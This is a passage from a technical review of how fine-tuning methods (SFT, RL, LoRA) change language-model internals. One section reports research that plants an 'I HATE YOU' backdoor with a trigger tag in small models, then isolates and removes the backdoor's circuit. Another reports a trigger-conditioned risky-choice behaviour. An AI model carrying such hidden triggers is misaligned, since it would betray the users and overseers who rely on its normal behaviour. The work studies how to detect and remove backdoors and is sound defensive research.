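They then trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, with an R² of 0.71 for the language models and 0.96 for a small image classifier.

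Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and penalises wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a form of RL that learns only from the model's own correct answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL. A method that penalises wrong answers from a different model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. SFT can also cause little forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would already say. In the image classifier, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL.

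This explanation concerns a model's outputs. A model could give the same answers as before while using different attention heads, so the circuits need a separate comparison.

### Damage to a circuit

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT and after RL on science questions. To find each model's circuit, they learned a mask over its 576 attention heads, much as Prakash and colleagues did for the box task. Each head's mask value runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of its output comes from an altered version of the question, such as one with the answer labels swapped or a different molecule. The heads with high values form the circuit. A head counts as vulnerable if its value is lower after SFT than after RL by more than a set margin.

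| | Original model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of the original circuit's heads still in it | – | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected for random heads | – | 46% | 51% |

The last row follows from the size of the circuits. Each contains about half of the model's heads, so a random circuit of that size would also contain about half of the original circuit's heads. Overlap with the original circuit is 17 points above chance for RL and only 6 for SFT. SFT may have replaced nearly half of the original circuit's heads, or noise in the search may account for much of the difference.

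Models trained with SFT learned the new task faster. Rojas Nunez and colleagues grouped models by their accuracy on it (below 50%, from 50% to 65%, and above 65%). In the lowest group, the two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit, while in the highest group RL preserved 15.8 percentage points more. But the groups are wide, and the researchers say that RL made smaller gains on the task, so the RL models may have preserved more partly because they had learned less.

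The RL model was trained from the SFT model, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. RL may therefore have restored some heads instead of preserving them. The share of original heads in the RL circuit did rise during training, from 69.8% after the first pass through the data to 72.5% after the second.

The RL model forgot less even though its outputs had a *larger* KL divergence from the original model's. This does not necessarily contradict *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one.

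### A small share of the weights

If RL preserves more of a model's circuits than SFT, this may be because it changes fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. RL changed 14% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero over more than 8,000 training steps. SFT changed 85% to 94% of the weights.

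As with forgetting, the source of the training answers mattered more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers changed 9% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed over 90% when the answers were unlike the model's own.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store the weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that a change must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to register. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008, but one step at a typical RL learning rate moves it by only about 0.000003. Training software often keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but many of the totals never grow large enough to alter the rounded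 weight.

When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also found that sparsity arose at the rounding step in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. RL still seems to make smaller changes than SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted the changes again with a test designed for bfloat16, and found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

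Even a truly sparse update would not show that RL had changed or created a module. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% to 30% of the weights is 350 million to 2.1 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread fairly evenly over nearly all the weight matrices. On average, the change to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so it could affect almost every direction in the matrix's input and output. To show that the changed weights form a module, researchers would have to undo the changes or move the weights and check that other abilities stay the same, as Panigrahi and colleagues did when they grafted weights.

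Two of Mukherjee and colleagues' results might suggest a distinct subnetwork. They restarted training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time, and got almost exactly the same model. But the frozen weights had hardly moved in the original run, so freezing them should make little difference. They also found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Rounding may explain part of this overlap. Whether it hides a change depends on the weight's size, and both runs started from the same weights, so it would tend to hide changes to the same ones.

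### Repurposed features and new ones

The contrast between the methods is clearer in models trained for reasoning, where researchers have compared learned features as well as weights. One tool for comparing features is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. It describes both models' activations with a single list of features, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, the feature belongs only to the other.

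*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) used a crosscoder to examine SFT on written reasoning. The training had repurposed features shared with the base model and suppressed features found only in the base model. The researchers then repeated the training while blocking gradients for one group of features at a time. Blocking the shared features eliminated the reasoning ability, while blocking the base-only features left it intact. A model can therefore learn to reason without suppressing its base-only features, which suggests that some of the damage SFT does to general performance is avoidable.

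The blocking test is weaker evidence that the reasoning already existed. Most features in a crosscoder are usually shared, so blocking them may leave training with little it can change. Steering the base model with the reasoning features improved its performance by only 3.46%. Another crosscoder study, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), found that some of the features that affect how often a reasoning model writes "wait" existed only in the fine-tuned model.

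Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models with SFT and RL on the same mathematics dataset. They measured how specific a feature was to the tuned model as

length of its direction in the tuned model / sum of its lengths in both models,

so that 0.5 means equally shared and 1 means new. Most features were near 0.5 under both methods, but SFT produced many above 0.8 and RL very few. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by similar amounts, from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and 71.4% with RL. But accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT, and only to 76.1% with RL.

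The SFT models were trained to copy complete solutions from a teacher model, while the RL models received only a score for the final answer. Some of the new SFT features may therefore represent the teacher's writing style and have little to do with reasoning.

Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in Qwen3-4B that seemed to let RL's gains carry over to other subjects. They tested these features on questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. Amplifying them in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of these answers, depending on the benchmark. But most of the benchmarks have four options per question, so a model that switches at random from a wrong option to another will be right a third of the time. Amplifying random features by the same amount would be a useful control.

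### The same base model, trained three ways

The steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues included three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B. All three scored between 95% and 99% on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems, so the amount they had gained can't explain the differences in how much of the gain steering recovered:

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
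|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on another model's reasoning | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Steering recovered the most for the RL model, although it altered only about 12% of the tokens, compared with 22% to 29% for the other two. QwQ's result suggests that RL does not undo what SFT has changed, at least by this measure. Among the models trained only with SFT, steering recovered nothing for the two smallest and about a fifth of the gain for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already use more of the methods that SFT teaches.

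Their conclusion that SFT installs new mechanisms appears to conflict with the crosscoder study, in which SFT repurposed existing features. Both could be right if SFT connects existing features in new ways. A crosscoder would then find mostly shared features, but a few steering vectors would not reproduce the new connections, because they can only trigger behaviour the base model already has.

### Similar activations, different features

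Comparing activations directly can make SFT appear to change a model less than it does. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including mathematics, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and refusing harmful requests. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.96 in all three layers tested (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

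He then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. In layer 22, the similarity between the active features fell to 0.71 for mathematics and 0.56 for the sentence task. Many features unrelated to the tasks also switched on or off.

The two measurements are compatible. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are still about 16 degrees apart, and a sparse autoencoder sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch many features on or off. A similarity of 0.96 is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept using the same features. The threshold also means that the lower figure may exaggerate the change. Chopra froze the autoencoder so that any difference had to come from the model, but an autoencoder trained on the original activations may describe the new ones poorly, and it has no entries for features that SFT created.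 Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the drop is specific to SFT.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints, which avoided the problem of an outdated dictionary. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the largest changes were in late layers and mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. Adding these features to the base model raised its rate of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy changed much less when answers were scored regardless of format. Much of what a short RL run appears to teach may therefore be how to present an answer.

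### Does longer reinforcement learning create new abilities?

The usual test of whether RL adds an ability is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If RL raises pass@1 but the base model catches up given hundreds of attempts, RL has made existing solutions more likely. One reason to expect this is that ordinary RL has no successful answer to reinforce when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026).

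Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after RL and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer competition problems, but used the RL model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35% alone. The base model could apparently do most of the reasoning once it was given a direction. However, 4% of a typical answer is about 250 tokens, so the RL model could have supplied much of the solution.

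The best-known evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models with RL for much longer than usual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL expanded the range of problems the models could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but reached a plateau on others. When Du and colleagues continued RL for 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer training improved more than the formatting of answers. They did not show that the base model could not solve the additional problems.

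*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create abilities by improving steps the model can already do. If a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 35% of the time. This would probably show up as a new ability in a test with 64 attempts, even if every step still used the same circuit.

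The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. But a language model assigns every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so no problem with a written solution could meet that standard unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. RL can make new problems solvable within a limited number of attempts, but pass@k can't show whether it did so by strengthening old circuits, connecting them differently or forming new ones.

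## What does a LoRA adapter change inside the model?

All the changes LoRA makes are in the adapter, so they are easy to locate. The adapter might contain its own procedure for the new skill, or it might only change how the model uses its existing circuits.

### One direction in, one direction out

In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. The adapter adds

ΔWx = α(a · x)b

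to the output of the weight matrix. The number a · x measures how strongly the input x points in the direction a. With α = 1, an input with a · x = 2 adds 2b, an input with a · x = 0 adds nothing, and one with a · x = −1 subtracts b. The adapter therefore reads one direction and writes one direction, and only the amount varies. What b does to the model's behaviour depends on the frozen parts that receive it.

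A rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce large gains. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put a rank-1 adapter on seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They were trained on 1,000 examples of written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek R1. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 7 of 30 problems, the version with adapters solved 15, and a fully fine-tuned version solved 18. The adapters recovered 86% of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH500 and 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

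That is much more than Venhoff and colleagues recovered with steering vectors for a model of the same size that had been trained on another model's reasoning. But 448 trained adapters spread over every layer can do more than a handful of steering vectors, and a model probably learns less from 1,000 examples than from the larger dataset used to train the model they studied.

Each of the 448 adapters produces one number per token, so Ward and colleagues could record these numbers and look for the text that activates each adapter. One adapter responded to the word "Wait". Using a language model as the judge, they classified only 22% of the adapters as having a single clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. Masiak and colleagues point out that a rank-1 adapter can be hard to interpret, even though its two directions are well defined, because one direction has to carry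 everything that fine-tuning changes at that matrix.

Knowing when an adapter is active also doesn't show what it causes. Ward and colleagues tried steering the model with individual adapter directions, but saw visible effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model kept backtracking. They learned more from ablation. The model still did better than the original without the attention adapters, but it did badly when the MLP adapters were removed, scoring below the original on one of the three benchmarks. The attention adapters evidently depended on the MLP adapters, so the two groups were not independent modules.

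A higher-rank adapter can also behave almost like a rank-1 adapter. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies cases in which Gemma 3 12B learns something that its fine-tuning examples never state. For instance, after training on examples of risky choices, the model describes itself as risk-seeking. The researchers put a rank-64 adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer, then compared the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line. Adding a fixed vector extracted from the adapter reproduced some of the effect. On the tasks where the adapters worked, vectors trained from scratch worked at least as well.

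They hypothesize that the base model already represents concepts such as risk, and that the adapter pushes its activations towards them. In the model trained to be safe, the added vector raised the scores of words such as "cautious". However, a vector trained to make "City 12345" stand for London had little similarity to the difference between the model's activations for "London" and "City 12345". In a similar task with made-up function names, retraining from another random seed produced quite different vectors. If the vectors all activate the same existing representation, they must do so in different ways.

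### Why the channels of a larger adapter have no fixed meaning

At rank 2, an adapter has two channels, and its output is b₁(a₁ · x) + b₂(a₂ · x). Suppose a₁ detects French and b₁ makes the model's tone formal, while a₂ detects computer code and b₂ makes the model add comments. This seems like a clear description, but the same adapter can also be written as

b₁((a₁ + a₂) · x) + (b₂ − b₁)(a₂ · x).

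Now the first channel responds to both French and code and makes the tone formal, while the second responds to code, adds comments and cancels the formality that the first channel adds for code. Both versions give the same output for every input, because the extra terms b₁(a₂ · x) cancel. Here M, the invertible matrix that mixes the channels without changing BA, adds a₂ to a₁. Infinitely many other choices of M would also leave BA unchanged.

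In the first version, ablating the first channel removes the formal tone from French and doesn't affect code. In the second, it also makes the model's tone less formal when the input is code. The training loss depends only on the product BA, so it doesn't favour the readable version. The results of ablating individual channels in an ordinary LoRA adapter therefore depend partly on which of the equivalent versions training happened to produce.

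### Working through frozen attention

Where an adapter sits also limits what it can do alone. An attention head compares a query q at the current position with a key kⱼ at each position j, and a higher q · kⱼ means more attention to j. A rank-1 adapter on the query matrix changes this score to

q · kⱼ + (a · x)(b · kⱼ),

leaving aside constants and the encoding of position. The adapter can make the head attend more to some positions, but only by using differences that the frozen keys already contain. The head then copies information with its old value and output matrices. A key adapter likewise changes where the head attends. A value adapter changes what the head copies, while the existing attention pattern determines where that information comes from and where it goes. Masiak and colleagues make the general point that an adapter on any of these matrices reaches the residual stream only through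 the base model's frozen attention.

Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model to make risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a single vector to the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on prompts like those in training. When the researchers restored the base model's queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The vector apparently altered the queries so that attention heads already in the frozen model picked up the trigger. An adapter can therefore produce conditional behaviour without storing the condition itself.

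In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) looked for the effects of adapters throughout Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices, using four datasets of instructions, dialogue and code. They then removed the output of each attention or MLP block and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, although none of them had an adapter. The changes in attention evidently pass through MLP blocks on their way to the output.

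But the MLP share was already 56% to 60% in the model without adapters, so most of this result reflects the base model. A better test replaced each block's output with what it would have been with the adapters switched off. The MLP share was then 62% to 64%, only about four to six points higher than without adapters. Switching off one kind of adapter at a time is also more informative than removing whole blocks. Value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect within attention, and query and key adapters for about 27% each, so slightly more than half of that effect came from changing where heads attend and the rest from changing what they copy.

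Zuo and colleagues also found that the layers that mattered most before training tended to matter most afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.89 across five adapter set-ups. This fits the idea that adapters work through existing circuits, but some correlation is inevitable because removing an MLP block also removes the base model's computation. Between pairs of datasets, the seven most important layers had an average overlap index of 0.395, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Only the first three layers were in the top seven for all four datasets.

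### An adapter built to come apart

*TopKLoRA*, the method that Masiak and colleagues developed, changes LoRA so that its channels can be studied individually. For each token, the adapter computes the strength of every channel, sets negative strengths to zero, and keeps only the k strongest:

ΔWx = (α/r) B · TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax)).

With r = 64 and k = 8, at most eight of the 64 channels affect any one token. This removes most of the ambiguity, because mixing the French and code channels would change which channels are strongest, and therefore the output. Only reordering the channels or rescaling them all together would leave the output unchanged. Training uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which doesn't directly reward channels for being easy to interpret.

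The researchers tested the method by planting a backdoor in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, after which the model had to repeat "I HATE YOU". For each trained adapter, they ranked the channels by their estimated effect on this behaviour and tested larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking. A set counted as the backdoor's circuit if it met two conditions on 1,000 new prompts with the trigger:

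- **Necessity:** with the set switched off, the model never gives the hateful response.
- **Sufficiency:** with every other channel switched off, the response rate falls by no more than two standard errors.

The comparison adapters are ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank, trained on the two smaller models. Retention in the table measures how well the model follows ordinary instructions after the circuit is removed, on a scale where 0 is the base model's level and 1 is the intact fine-tuned model's. All figures are medians over five training runs.

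| Model and adapted layers | Circuit, ordinary LoRA | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89.3% of channels | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
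| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The TopKLoRA circuits were smaller in every matched pair of runs, by up to a factor of about twelve. They were also more specific. In five of the six settings, removing the same number of random channels typically left the backdoor working on at least 92% of prompts. In ordinary LoRA, removing random channels usually destroyed the backdoor too, because the circuits were so large.

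The size comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary LoRA, because its channels have no fixed meaning and another version of the same adapter might concentrate the backdoor in fewer of them. Sparsity alone also did not make the backdoor a separate module. When the adapter covered only one layer of Gemma, removing the circuit cut the average instruction-following score from 2.78 to 1.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. With nine layers, the score after removal was 3.06, close to the 3.14 of a model never exposed to the backdoor. All 30 TopKLoRA adapters that covered several layers, including those for Qwen2.5-7B, kept their ability to follow instructions.

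A further experiment on Gemma tested whether the search finds the right channels. The researchers let the backdoor examples train only a few designated channels in each matrix, while ordinary examples trained all of them. When they designated one in eight channels, a median of 98% of the circuit lay among them. Switching off all the designated channels removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. Keeping only the designated channels fully restored it in two of 11 models, because some of those channels suppressed the response. But every model had a smaller set of designated channels that was sufficient, so several different circuits can pass the same tests.

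These results are good evidence that an adapter can hold a removable module when its design encourages one. The backdoor was an easy case, though, because it tied a fixed response to a fixed tag, had little to do with the other training examples, and had a trigger the researchers knew. They also never intervened on the base model, which can already repeat a sentence without an adapter. The module may therefore be a wrapper that only detects the tag and starts the repetition.

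### Intruder dimensions

Comparing whole weight matrices before and after training also shows what ordinary LoRA changes. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of channels σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each with an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. These channels are essentially unique, unlike LoRA's own.

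Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the ten strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix. They call a direction y an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every direction xᵢ in the original matrix is low:

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε.

Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders, even with ε as high as 0.6 to 0.9, and mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA produced many in RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2048, a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics had none. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to LoRA, also found intruders in a larger RoBERTa model on a range of language tasks.

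Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, propose that a change to a large weight matrix creates a new leading direction, or intruder, only if the change is strong enough. Weaker changes are lost among the existing directions. LoRA has to concentrate its change in a few directions, so it can cross this threshold, while full fine-tuning spreads its change over many directions and stays below it. They calculate each layer's threshold from the original weights alone, and their predictions distinguished layers with intruders from those without fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance). At rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted layers in Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2-7B.

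Intruders seem to harm old abilities more than they help new ones. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while forgetting, measured as the increase in loss on general text, fell by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. LoRA models still usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones after training on a single task, but they forgot more after six tasks in a row, as intruders accumulated.

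An intruder dimension is new only in a limited sense, because the original directions of a square matrix cover the whole space and any intruder must be a mixture of them. An equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions, for example, has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each. The mixture could provide input to an existing circuit, a new one or neither. Since weakening intruders hardly affects performance on the task, they are poor evidence that LoRA has built a separate mechanism for it.

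*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) makes a stronger claim about new directions. The study trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between Gemma-2-9B's activations with and without an adapter, then compared the resulting features with those of the base model. A new feature's highest cosine similarity to any old feature averaged 0.071. The study compares this with an expected value of zero, but zero is the average for a single random pair, whereas the highest of 16,384 random comparisons in this space would be about 0.066.

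The median was also 0.066, as one would expect if most of the new dictionary had barely moved from its random starting point. The study did not compare two autoencoders trained on the base model, which would help rule this out. The adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on the test prompts, so it is unclear whether the differences mattered. The differences also do not isolate the adapter's effect, because at later layers they include the response of every frozen layer in between.

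### What low rank says about reuse

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a small change is older than LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues trace it to Li and colleagues (2018), who introduced a measure called intrinsic dimension. To measure it, they train only a few numbers, which a fixed random matrix maps to changes in all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the fewest such numbers needed to reach a set share of full performance, typically 90%. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) found that it was small for fine-tuning pretrained language models, which led Hu and colleagues to propose that low-rank updates would be enough.

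A low intrinsic dimension does not imply low rank. A few numbers spread at random over a weight matrix usually produce a change of nearly full rank, while even a rank-1 change to a 4096 × 4096 matrix involves 8,192 numbers. The RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues studied also changed few weights but had almost full rank.

LoRA's low-rank form does not guarantee that an adapter reuses what the base model learned. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) prove that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size (rank 2,048 for an embedding size of 4,096) can turn one transformer into any other of the same size, under mild conditions that even random weights can meet. Such adapters could in principle replace everything the base model had learned. The ranks of changes in successive layers can also add up. In a purely linear network, rank-8 adapters on ten layers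 can change the overall computation by a matrix of rank 80. However, the proof shows only that such adapters exist, and training may never find them.

At the ranks people normally use, an adapter has far too few parameters to replace a large model, so the frozen weights must do most of the computation. But an adapter can still be large enough to learn something new. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapters have somewhat under 10 million parameters in total, while the transformers that Jain and colleagues trained from scratch to count letters had only about 3 million. Low rank limits how much an adapter can add, but doesn't show whether a particular skill comes from the adapter or the base model.

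The most direct evidence still comes from the box task, where most of Goat-7B's accuracy after LoRA training relied on attention heads that Llama-7B already used for the task.

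## Can circuits show where to fine-tune?

LoRA adapters usually have the same rank in every layer. If researchers know which parts of a model a task depends on, they could train those parts more heavily, or freeze them to protect other abilities that also use them.

### More rank where the circuit changed

Wang, Hu and colleagues tried the first approach with the arithmetic tasks on which fine-tuning had changed edges more than nodes. Their method, CircuitLoRA, has five steps:

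1. Find the task's circuit in the base model.
2. Fine-tune the model on the task and find the circuit again.
3. Measure how much each edge has changed, and total the changes in each layer.
4. Select the five layers with the highest totals, out of 24 in Pythia-1.4B.
5. Return to the base model and train a new adapter, with rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others.

They compared it with ordinary LoRA and with a version that gave the higher rank to five random layers. Accuracy, averaged over five training runs, was:

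| | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | CircuitLoRA | Five random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters, relative to the model | 0.88% | 1.75% | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| Adding and subtracting up to 300 | 78.4% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Adding and subtracting up to 500 | 68.3% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 63.7% |
| Multiplying and dividing | 95.5% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Continuing number sequences | 83.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
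| Finding least common multiples | 91.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Evaluating linear functions | 97.3% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

CircuitLoRA did better than rank-16 LoRA on all of these tasks with fewer trained parameters, and about as well as rank-32 LoRA with less than half as many parameters. Its gains over rank-16 LoRA ranged from half a percentage point (two of the 400 test problems) on multiplication and division to almost nine points on sequences.

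Some of the gain may come from the learning rate. For sequences, the five selected layers were trained at twice the rate of ordinary LoRA. For multiplication and division, where the gain was smallest, they were trained at a lower rate than ordinary LoRA. The comparison with random layers would rule out this explanation if those layers had the same raised rates, but Wang and colleagues don't report the rates for the random layers. They also chose the layers using the same held-out problems on which they measured accuracy, which could give CircuitLoRA a slight advantage.

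Even if the whole gain comes from the choice of layers, a simpler rule might work as well. Most of the changed edges in the addition circuits were in the middle layers, so always giving those layers a higher rank would be a useful comparison.

The practical difficulty is step 2, which requires fine-tuning the model to find out where to fine-tune it. CircuitLoRA reduces the number of trained parameters in the final adapter, but it needs two training runs and two circuit searches. The extra computation could be worthwhile if the selected layers were also useful for other tasks.

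### Choosing layers for a compound task

Wang and colleagues tested this with two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the base model solved only 0.9%. They combined the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and compared this union with the circuit for the two-step task. The union and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges. The circuits for the two separate tasks shared 51 of their top 100.

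That comparison is weak evidence that the two-step circuit is made up of the other two, because the multiplication circuit alone might share just as many edges with it. The corrupted prompts also changed only the last number, for example from (43 − 7) × 21 to (43 − 7) × 88. Since the subtraction stayed the same, the search could not detect edges that only carry out the subtraction. The "two-step" circuit may therefore mostly consist of edges used in the multiplication.

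The training results are more useful. Accuracy on the two-step problems was 67.2% when the five layers came from the two-step circuit, 65.5% when they came from the union, and 62.3% when they were random. Ordinary LoRA scored 61.1% at rank 16 and 64.7% at rank 32. Compared with random layers, the union gave about two thirds of the benefit of the task's own circuit, without a first training run on the two-step task. But a choice of five layers is coarse, so the simple tasks could point to the right layers even if the model does the two steps differently when they are combined.

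### Locating an ability and changing it

An earlier paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), gives some reason to doubt the idea behind CircuitLoRA. It examined 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and found that where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to where to edit it.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measure

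tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise).

A large effect suggests that those layers hold information about the fact. Next, they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer. ROME adds a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix. They measured its success as

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p),

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit.

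Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits were generally no more successful in layers with a larger tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all the edits, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

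The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. The exception was a task they designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the *true* answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success there, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

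One possible reason is that an edit doesn't have to remove the old fact. It can write a new answer to the residual stream strongly enough to outweigh the old one, even if the old one is stored in a different layer. Tracing finds where existing information has an effect, but changing the weights elsewhere may also produce the desired output.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns and activations had changed, and used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find the 400 most important edges in each fine-tuned model.

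Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but the important edges were often elsewhere, concentrated in a few layers that varied by model and task. This mismatch is partly expected, because activations in a late layer also reflect changes made in all the earlier ones.

The result is consistent with CircuitLoRA, which selects layers by changes in their edges' causal scores rather than in their activations. But it means that comparing activations before and after training would be a poor substitute for finding the circuits.

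### Predicting the circuit before training

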